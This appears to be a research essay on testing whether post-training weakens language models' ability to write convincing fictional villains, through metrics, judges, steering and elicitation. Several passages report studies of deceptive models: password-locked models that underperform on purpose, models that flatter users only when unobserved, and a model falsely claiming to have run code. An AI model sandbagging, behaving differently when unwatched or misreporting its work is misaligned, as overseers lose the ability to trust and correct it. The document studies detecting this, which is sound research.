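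Automatic measures of variety cost less than human readers but can't replace them. The usual method turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measures how similar the lists are. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared this method with human judgements of 90 pairs of AI responses. Embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.417 with judgements of similar meaning, compared with 0.606 for a method that matched the texts sentence by sentence. Five speeches against the same curator share a topic, so their embeddings would probably be similar even if the model had made the speakers very different.

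A model can also score well on variety because it writes badly. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), one training method produced the stories whose embeddings were farthest apart, but only 1.7% of the stories counted as complete.

Researchers should report the best of several attempts as well as the average. West and Potts argue that people usually judge art by the best work and not the typical one. The two measures can rank models differently. If scores follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the best of 16 attempts is on average about

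$$\mu + 1.77\,\sigma.$$

Suppose a base model's villains average 4.5 out of 10 with a standard deviation of 2, and the assistant's average 6 with a standard deviation of 0.8. The best of 16 villains from the assistant would score about 7.4, compared with 8.0 for the base model. Post-training would then have made the model more dependable but made its best villains worse.

The best of sixteen attempts doesn't show that a model can write villains reliably, because someone has to find it among the other fifteen. Each model should get the same number of attempts, and the readers who score the best scene should not be the ones who chose it. Otherwise a scene that one reader happened to overrate will be chosen and keep its inflated score. Refusals should be counted separately, as before.

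### How far model judges agree with readers

Expert reading is slow and expensive, so researchers will be tempted to use a language model as the judge. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) tested one such judge on 100 stories by people and 100 by five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Human readers found the two sets about equally creative, rating the human stories 3.16 out of 5 on average and the AI stories 3.27. The judge gave every AI story a 5 for creativity.

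On the human stories, where the judge's scores varied more, Tutone and colleagues measured agreement between the judge and the readers with Kendall's tau. Tau is the share of story pairs that both ranked in the same order minus the share they ranked in opposite orders. It was 0.23 for creativity, so, ignoring ties, they ranked about 61% of pairs the same way, compared with 50% by chance. Tau was 0.01 for surprise and highest, at 0.31, for elaboration, which is closely related to length and detail.

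A judge can also be too strict. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) counted a plot as creative if the judge gave it at least 4 for both logic and originality. Only 3 of the 150 plots in the creative set passed, and none of the 150 in the uncreative set did.

Other results are more encouraging. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a 2024 study of psychological depth in which models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.51 on average. It also cites a 2026 comparison on 200 stories, where three model judges reached fair to moderate agreement with human annotators and Gemini-3-Flash did best. In another 2024 study, three older models' judgements had almost no correlation with experts' judgements, but the experts' agreement with one another was only 0.41.

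Tutone and colleagues used a single open model as their judge, so the strongest current models may do better. But a preference for AI prose would be especially harmful here, because the assistant's scenes probably resemble typical AI prose more than the base model's do. A judge with that preference could rate the assistant higher even if the assistant had lost much of its range. Before relying on a judge, researchers should compare its ratings with experts' ratings of villain scenes from both models.

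A model judge is better suited to some parts of the test, such as checking whether the guardian gave two different figures for the same account, whether a trustee named his real reason, and whether a scene contains a refusal. People can easily verify a sample of its answers.

### What comparisons of base and post-trained models have found

The poetry experiment by West and Potts is the closest to this design because people judged the writing. They compared the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model with two post-trained versions, Meta's own and one trained with an open recipe called Tulu 3. Each model wrote four-line poems on coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones. For each topic, people compared random pairs from a pool of 15 poems, five per model, with separate sets of comparisons for originality, pleasantness and preference.

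| Contests won, out of four | Originality | Pleasantness | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Meta's post-trained version | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Tulu 3 version | 0 | 2 | 2 |

If the three models were equally original, the base model would win all four originality contests only about 1.2% of the time, since $(1/3)^4 = 1/81$. Its four losses on pleasantness are much weaker evidence, because an equally pleasant model would lose all four about 20% of the time. The poems also show the loss of variety, since Meta's post-trained model began nearly all its coffee poems with either "Rich aroma fills the air" or "Steaming cup, aromatic delight".

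This is good evidence that post-training can make short poems more alike and less original. It doesn't show that the models had lost the ability to write original ones, because each model received one simple prompt in its own format. A four-line poem about coffee also doesn't test whether a model can write a villain's motives or lies.

Li and colleagues used real fiction and followed one model through post-training. A classifier labelled each sentence's main emotion, with "conflict" covering anger, annoyance, disapproval and disgust. The table gives the results for *New Yorker* stories. Its last row shows how much the five continuations of the same opening differed in style, relative to the base model.

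| | Human authors | Base model | After fine-tuning | After DPO | Finished assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict sentences | 20.0% | 46.7% | 10.6% | 8.4% | 7.7% |
| Neutral sentences | 28.7% | 13.2% | 35.0% | 43.1% | 45.1% |
| Variation among continuations | – | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.43 |

The base model wrote more than twice as much conflict as the human authors, and the finished assistant wrote less than half as much. Neither amount is obviously better for writing villains. The base model might have every trustee shout at Ines, while the assistant's neutral sentences could be skilful concealment or dullness. Li and colleagues had no readers rate the stories, and they make no claim about quality.

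The fall in variation at DPO is the most reliable of these results, because the models before and after that stage used the same format and wrote continuations of broadly similar length. Jun and colleagues also saw fidelity to immoral characters fall at the DPO stage in a related OLMo model. Their finding fits with this one, but it concerns consistency with a profile rather than style.

Karouzos and colleagues found that post-training made OLMo-3-7B's stories more alike. They also tested versions trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without supervised fine-tuning or DPO. These versions kept almost all of the base model's variety in creative writing, but a model judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time, compared with over 97% for the fully post-trained versions. Karouzos and colleagues treat such ratings of creative work as supplementary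 because model judges have known problems, so the actual improvement from full post-training may be smaller.

The loss of variety also depended on how it was measured. A classifier that detects contradictions still showed that the finished assistant's stories described logically different events. Similarly, five villains could commit different crimes but have the same personality.

No study seems to have measured both a dark-persona direction and the quality of the villains that the same model writes. Part of such a study could follow *From Passive to Persuasive*, in which Chebrolu, Jaidka and Yeo (2025) steered Llama-3.1-8B towards empathy and had three annotators rate the replies for quality as well as emotional tone. Replies scored 3.53 out of 5 overall with steering at carefully chosen places, 2.76 with steering at every layer and token, and 2.54 without steering. The groups were small,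 with 10 to 46 replies each, and empathy is very different from malice, but the experiment shows that researchers can collect human ratings of steered text.

OLMo-3-7B would be a natural first model to test for its range of villains, because its checkpoints are public and Moskvoretskii and colleagues have already extracted evil vectors from the base model and every stage of post-training.

### Working through an invented result

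Suppose researchers run the museum task on an assistant. Steering with an evil vector raises the assistant's trait score from 15 to 80, but readers identify the trustees it writes while steered only 28% of the time, compared with 62% for the unsteered base model's trustees and 20% by guessing. The experts also rate the base model's scenes as competently written.

The trait score is consistent with all four hypotheses about weak villains, so the 62% result is much more informative. It is strong evidence against the hypothesis that the model never learned this skill, although the base model might still be unable to sustain a lie for twelve chapters.

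If the ability is intact but a trained response overrides it, we might expect steering to remove the refusals and apologies and leave good villains. The 28% score counts somewhat against that explanation, but the vector could have removed the refusals and flattened the villains at the same time. If the ability is intact but rarely used, a low score is unsurprising, since a push towards malice doesn't by itself make the model give each trustee a different reason. If post-training degraded the ability, we would also expect a low score.

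Some invented probabilities show how this changes the odds:

| Hypothesis | Before | Chance of this result | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact but overridden | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| Intact but rarely used | 25% | 40% | 39% |
| Degraded | 25% | 40% | 39% |
| Never acquired | 25% | 2% | 2% |

The result nearly eliminates one hypothesis but doesn't show whether the ability is degraded or just rarely used. To help find out, the researchers could steer the base model with its own evil vector. If its score also drops from 62% to about 28%, steering alone can account for the assistant's low score. They could also test the assistant without steering, using the best brief they can find. A score near 60% would show that it can still write distinct villains. A score near 30%, even after a long search for a good brief, would suggest that the ability has degraded, though a small amount of fine-tuning might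 still restore it.

The number of scenes they need depends on the difference they want to detect. For two models with true accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of independent answers per model is roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1 - p_1) + p_2(1 - p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}.$$

This gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. For 28% and 62%, $n$ is about 30. Comparing 28% with guessing doesn't require the second term in the square brackets, because the guessing rate is known to be exactly 20%.

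But answers about the same scene aren't independent, because a confusing scene misleads everyone. Suppose five readers each judge a different speech from every scene, and their answers have a correlation of 0.2. The researchers need $1 + (5 - 1) \times 0.2 = 1.8$ times as many answers as they would if the answers were independent.

| Comparison | Independent answers per model | Scenes per model |
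|---|---|---|
| 28% and 62% | 30 | 11 |
| 28% and guessing (20%) | 247 | 89 |
| 52% and 62% | 381 | 137 |

These numbers apply when each reader judges only one speech. If readers judge several, each reader's answers will also be correlated, and the analysis has to allow for that, as the comparison of trained and general readers did.

Eleven scenes are enough to show that the steered assistant does worse than the base model, but far too few to show that an ability is intact. If the unsteered assistant and the base model each scored 62% on 11 scenes, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 24 percentage points, so the assistant could still be much worse than the base model. With 137 scenes each, the margin would be about 7 points.

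## Testing whether a small push restores the ability

If an assistant writes villains poorly by default, researchers can look for the smallest push that makes it write them well. A smaller push gives stronger evidence that the model already had the ability, because it adds less new information. A few sentences added to a prompt could hardly teach a model to write a liar well, but a million words of training text might.

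In the museum scene, five trustees each hide a different reason for dismissing Ines. Suppose readers identify the right reason 62% of the time when the base model writes the speeches, and 30% of the time when the assistant writes them from a one-line prompt.

### A fuller brief

The weakest push is to tell the assistant more, such as each trustee's reason, what he stands to lose, and who at the table already suspects him. If accuracy then rises to 62%, the assistant has almost certainly kept the ability, because its parameters haven't changed.

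However, the brief must not supply the ability being tested. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) counts a model as having a capability if some "reasonable" prompt brings it out, meaning one that doesn't itself supply the capability. In the paper's example of translating French words, a prompt may tell the model to imitate a professional translator, but it may not include a French dictionary. Telling the assistant that one trustee forged a document in the archive is reasonable by this definition. Telling it that the trustee should ask about the roof whenever Ines mentions the archive is closer to including the dictionary, because it supplies the evasion.

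A long brief can also fail. Jun and colleagues used profiles of immoral characters that averaged 570 words and about 142 separate facts, and the models still portrayed these characters worse than moral ones. Presenting the same facts as a form or as continuous prose made little difference. But a profile describes a character in general, and a model may need a brief that states what he is hiding in the particular scene. Motive seems to matter most. When Jun and colleagues reversed only a character's motivations, or only his goal or morality, the score changed by roughly half as much as when they reversed the whole profile. The failure of one brief is therefore weak evidence that a brief with different content would fail.

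### Example scenes

The next push is to put a few finished scenes in the prompt. Yi and colleagues gave their models no examples, so the low villain scores in Moral RolePlay don't show how much examples would help. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found that examples or simple rewording brought back much of the factual knowledge that developers had tried to remove from a model.

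Success with examples is still strong evidence, but the model may copy a villain from the examples instead of inventing one. If an example contains a forger who keeps steering the conversation away from an archive, the model can reuse him. The examples should therefore have different motives and settings from the requested scenes, perhaps featuring a poisoner and a blackmailer, and readers should check the new scenes for tactics copied from the examples.

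There is good evidence that examples can fail where a stronger push succeeds, so testing with examples alone can lead us to underestimate what a model can do. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, each prompt gave the model 20 excerpts by the well-known author it had to imitate, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what should happen. Readers trained in creative writing still preferred the human excerpts. After GPT-4o was fine-tuned on the authors' books, the same readers slightly preferred its text to the human versions.

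### Many attempts and a selection

Researchers can also let the assistant write the scene many times and keep the best version. If 2% of its attempts are good, the chance of at least one good scene in 100 attempts is

$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 87\%.$$

Finding a good villain scene among several samples shows that the model can produce one, but the person who chooses it contributes some of the skill. Choosing one scene out of 16 adds at most $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits of guidance. Choosing the best of 16 continuations at each of ten points in the scene adds up to 40 bits, and that person may then have determined much of the plot. The fairest test allows a single choice between whole scenes and reports how many of them were good.

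If a model fails a hundred times to write a convincing villain, that is weak evidence that it can't, because the attempts may all be versions of the same scene. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) found that changing the sampling settings could make stories less alike in models without alignment training but had little effect in preference-tuned ones. None of the other common remedies it tested made a meaningful difference. An assistant that can write a convincing forger might therefore write the same sneering trustee every time until it gets a different prompt.

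### Fine-tuning on a few scenes

If prompts and selection fail, researchers can fine-tune the assistant on well-written villain scenes. Fine-tuning changes its parameters, so better villain writing afterward could mean that training restored the ability or taught it for the first time.

Greenblatt and colleagues studied the first possibility by deliberately hiding abilities. They trained models to solve problems properly only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. In one case, a coding model with 7 billion parameters answered like one with 1 billion. They then fine-tuned the locked models on correct solutions, without the password.

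For tasks with long answers, such as coding or mathematics problems, training on a single solution often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, possibly because each answer contains little information. Training on one area of mathematics also restored performance in the others. But when the solutions came from a weaker model and were often wrong, performance stayed well below its earlier level no matter how many of them the researchers used. Similarly, training an assistant on fifty mediocre villain scenes might keep it from writing the better ones it is capable of.

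The single-solution result may not carry over to fiction. The password works like a switch for strong behaviour that the researchers had specifically trained. In a small experiment, unlocking models trained from scratch with a password lock took two to four times as much data as unlocking models that had the lock added later by fine-tuning. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) argues that password-locked models are so easy to unlock that success on them mostly reflects the weakness of the lock. Post-training has no password, and it could affect a villain's motive, voice and lies in different ways.

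The study of famous authors is more relevant to writing villains, because it tested literary prose with expert readers. Its researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, cut into excerpts of 250 to 650 words. The models then wrote passages of up to 450 words. According to the study's statistical model, trained readers would choose the fine-tuned text over the human text 58% of the time for quality and 74% for faithfulness to the author's style. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* reports that experts preferred the AI text in 62% of cases after fine-tuning, for reasons such as narrative voice and the characters' inner lives.

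This was much more than a small push. Training and generation cost a median of \$81 per author, which at the study's prices implies about 3 million training tokens, whereas fifty villain scenes of 600 words come to about 40,000. The amount of text had almost no relation to how well a model did, which might suggest that the training brought out something GPT-4o had already learned. But even the smallest set was close to a million tokens, and the study had no control model that had never read these authors.

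Because the prompts also specified what should happen in each passage, the fine-tuned models had to find the right voice but didn't have to invent a motive or keep a lie going. Some of the improvement came from losing surface habits, since an AI detector flagged 97% of the prompted texts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. This is another reason to have readers rate motive and concealment separately from the prose.

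In *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026) go further and train a model to write whole books. They work at Pageshift Entertainment, which develops such models. They summarise public-domain novels at several levels, from premise to scene, and train the model to expand the premise into the book. They report better writing quality than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Like Yi and colleagues, they think assistant training discourages the deception that fiction needs, and they think it also discourages moral ambiguity and unreliable narrators. Training on entire novels could restore these skills or teach them from scratch, and the result doesn't show which happened.

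### Restoring or teaching

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, say that fine-tuning elicits a capability if it brings out structure the model already had, and teaches one if it adds structure the model lacked. Both can start from the same poor score and end at the same good one. The difference should lie in how much the model has to learn on the way, which they measure as

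$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i - nL.$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the number of bits the model needs to encode example $i$ just before training on it, so a surprising example has a high value. $L$ is the finished model's average number of bits per new example.

Suppose each training scene has one marked choice, such as which of 64 evasions a trustee uses. Encoding that choice takes 6 bits if the model can only guess. If an assistant takes 6, 3, 2, 2 and 2 bits on its first five scenes and its final average is 2 bits per scene, then $\text{EDL} = 15 - 10 = 5$ bits. If another model falls steadily from 6 bits to 2 over 2,000 scenes, it averages 4 bits over those scenes, and $\text{EDL} = 2{,}000 \times (4 - 2) = 4{,}000$ bits.

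*Bits That Count* applied this measure to arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and other tasks. Eliciting an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, and sometimes a single example was enough to produce a large share of a model's best performance. For fiction, the measure has the usual weakness that predicting an author's choice is easier than inventing it. Learning curves based on readers' ratings avoid this problem but cost more.

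A learning curve also needs something to compare it with. As Deeb and Roger (2024) point out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, a number of training steps can't by itself show whether information was hidden or gone. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, provide the comparison with a control that never had the skill:

1. They trained one small model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a control on the English alone.
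2. They trained the bilingual model to imitate the control's outputs until the two behaved almost identically, even on Korean text.
3. They trained both on Korean and measured how fast each improved.

The formerly bilingual model learned Korean much faster than the control, although their outputs had been nearly the same beforehand. A similar experiment with multiplication and division gave the same result. Two assistants could therefore write equally flat villains even if only one of them still has the underlying capability to write better ones.

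They also trained a new model from random parameters to imitate the control, and it learned Korean about as slowly as the control did. This matters because developers often train small assistants on the outputs of larger ones. An assistant trained mainly this way might copy its teacher's stock villains without acquiring the teacher's unused ability to write good ones.

### Reading a pair of learning curves

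Suppose researchers fine-tune the assistant on villain scenes written by humans. They also fine-tune a control model on the same scenes. The control has the same architecture and post-training as the assistant, but its pretraining text contained no villain fiction. The table gives invented figures for how accurately readers identify the trustees' reasons. Accuracy is 62% for the base model and 20% for guessing.

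| Training scenes | Assistant | Control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 21% |
| 10 | 48% | 22% |
| 50 | 62% | 25% |
| 200 | 63% | 35% |
| 500 | 63% | 46% |
| 2,000 | 64% | 62% |

The assistant reaches the base model's level after 50 scenes, and the control needs 2,000. The assistant's higher starting point explains little of this difference, because the control reaches 30% after roughly 125 scenes and still needs almost 1,900 more. The control improved very little in its first 50 scenes, so most of the assistant's gain must depend on something it already had.

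The model may have kept only part of the ability. A person who relearns a childhood language in a month has kept a lot of it, but couldn't have held a conversation the month before. If a long search for prompts had failed, these curves would fit two explanations equally well: post-training slightly damaged the ability, or it made the ability hard to reach. If the assistant had needed 1,500 scenes, the better explanation would be that the scenes taught it the ability.

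The base model should get the same 50 scenes, because they might improve it too. If they raise its accuracy from 62% to 70%, the assistant hasn't caught up. Measured from the guessing rate, it has recovered

$$\frac{62 - 20}{70 - 20} = 84\%$$

of what the base model can do with the same help.

A rapid early gain can also be misleading. Donoway and colleagues warn that models often learn a task's format before the task itself. The first ten scenes might only teach the assistant to stop ending with a confession, which would make the trustees easier to tell apart without improving their lies. The control would probably learn this just as quickly, so a jump in both curves likely comes from learning the format.

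The control is the hardest part. The models in the Korean experiment had only 100 million parameters, which made them far too small to write the museum scene, and pretraining a larger model twice is expensive. Filtering is also difficult because news, history and court reports are full of examples of deceit.

A model that has had an ability removed can also recover it less than a control does. *UNO* (2025) compared image generators from which researchers had removed a category of picture with generators retrained without that category. After brief training on 20 examples, every altered model trained on celebrity faces recovered the category more than its control did, while every altered model trained on handwritten digits recovered it less. It would therefore be hard to interpret an assistant learning to write villains more slowly than the control. The assistant might have no trace of the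 skill, or post-training might have made it resistant to learning this kind of text.

### Kinds of villain absent from the training scenes

A second way to tell whether retraining restored an ability or taught it anew is to test the model on kinds of villain that weren't in the retraining data. Deeb and Roger developed this test for facts, such as the years of historical events, that other researchers' methods were supposed to have removed from a model. They divided the questions into five groups of 157, retrained the model on four groups and tested it on the fifth. Knowing one date doesn't reveal another, so any improvement on the fifth had to come from information still in the model.

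For facts learned in pretraining, the retrained models recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same retraining. As a check, Deeb and Roger retrained a model on the birth years of some invented people it had never seen. Its best accuracy on the remaining people was 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. When they first taught a model these birth years and then tried to remove them, retraining recovered less than 35% of the original accuracy for two of the three removal methods. So training can make some information very hard to recover, at least when the model learned it late.

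Villains don't divide as neatly as dates. Someone who learns to write a greedy liar has learned something about writing a frightened one, and Deeb and Roger say that their method doesn't extend to skills for this reason. The control model can measure how much carries over. Suppose the 50 training scenes include only greedy, resentful and self-righteous villains, and readers then judge the cruel trustee and the forger:

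| | Kinds in the training scenes | New kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant after 50 scenes | 62% | 58% |
| Control after 2,000 scenes | 62% | 34% |

The control has learned the three kinds it saw and little else. The assistant does almost as well on kinds it didn't see as on those it did, which is much easier to explain if it already knew how to write them. If the control had also scored 58% on the new kinds, the assistant's result would only show that the skill transfers easily.

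Researchers should deliberately choose which kinds of villain to leave out of the scenes. If there are 20 equally common kinds and the scenes are a random sample, it takes about 72 scenes on average to include every kind. This follows from a standard result that Donoway and colleagues use to model teaching. A random set of 50 scenes would probably leave out one or two kinds, but the researchers would not have chosen which ones.

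Another copy of the assistant should be trained on equally good scenes without villains. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) makes a similar comparison by retraining models on material they had forgotten, material they had kept, or unrelated text. If the scenes without villains improve the assistant's villains as much as villain scenes do, its problem was probably with storytelling in general. If they don't, the villain-writing ability could still be there, since Greenblatt and colleagues found that training on an area they hadn't locked did little to unlock the areas they had.

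### Limiting how much the model can change

Researchers can make the push smaller by restricting how many parameters it changes. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could close as much as half the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands of parameters closed 95% of it. A change this small can't store much new skill, but it can redirect a model towards skills it already has.

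Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) turned this into a test for hidden behaviours in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. They built five pairs of models from Qwen3-8B. One model in each pair behaved badly, for example by flattering a user's faulty reasoning, but only when the prompt indicated that nobody was checking its answers. The other always behaved well. Ten prompt-based tests failed to distinguish the two models in each pair. Fine-tuning 5% of the parameters on 450 open examples of the behaviour distinguished them, because the models that already had the behaviour learned to show it faster. When the researchers trained too many parameters, the difference disappeared because every model could learn the behaviour from the examples.

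The same method worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B sometimes claims to have run code that it hasn't. Training 5% of the parameters in a small add-on module produced 64% of the effect of training the whole module. For angry outbursts, which an earlier search had not found in this model, it produced 0%.

For villains, though, this method could make a missing habit look like a missing ability. Kane and colleagues also trained Gemma-3-27B to answer English questions in Greek, and it needed at least 25% of the module's parameters to learn this as well as it did with all of them. For expressions of distress, which Gemma is prone to, it needed only 5%. Gemma can write Greek, but it doesn't tend to answer English questions in it. An assistant might likewise be slow to adopt subtle villains even though it can write them, so a slow curve is weaker evidence against the ability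 than a fast curve is for it.

### When every push fails

If the assistant still scores 30% after a careful brief, good examples, a hundred attempts and fine-tuning on 50 scenes, the ability may be gone, or the researchers may not have found the right push. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) note in *The Elicitation Game* that people have often discovered new abilities in language models, sometimes long after their release.

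Fine-tuning can fail for mundane reasons, such as a wrong learning rate or poor scenes. The forum post *thoughts on the nature of capability elicitation* discusses a case in which fine-tuning failed to bring out GPT-3.5's ability to play chess, and argues that the result of fine-tuning can depend heavily on how the examples are formatted. If the villains in a model's earlier training data appeared mostly in novels, fine-tuning on continuous prose may work better than fine-tuning on chat replies.

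Researchers can make a failure more informative by testing the same procedure on a model known to have the skill. They could take a model that writes good villains, train it to write stock ones unless a password appears, and then try to recover the good ones without the password. If 50 scenes restore the locked model but don't improve the assistant's villains, a faulty procedure is a less likely explanation, though still a possible one, because a password lock may be much easier to undo than whatever post-training did to the assistant. A harder test would hide the skill in several ways, for example by training one copy to lose track of its lies and another to give every villain the same motive, and check that the procedure recovers the skill in each copy.
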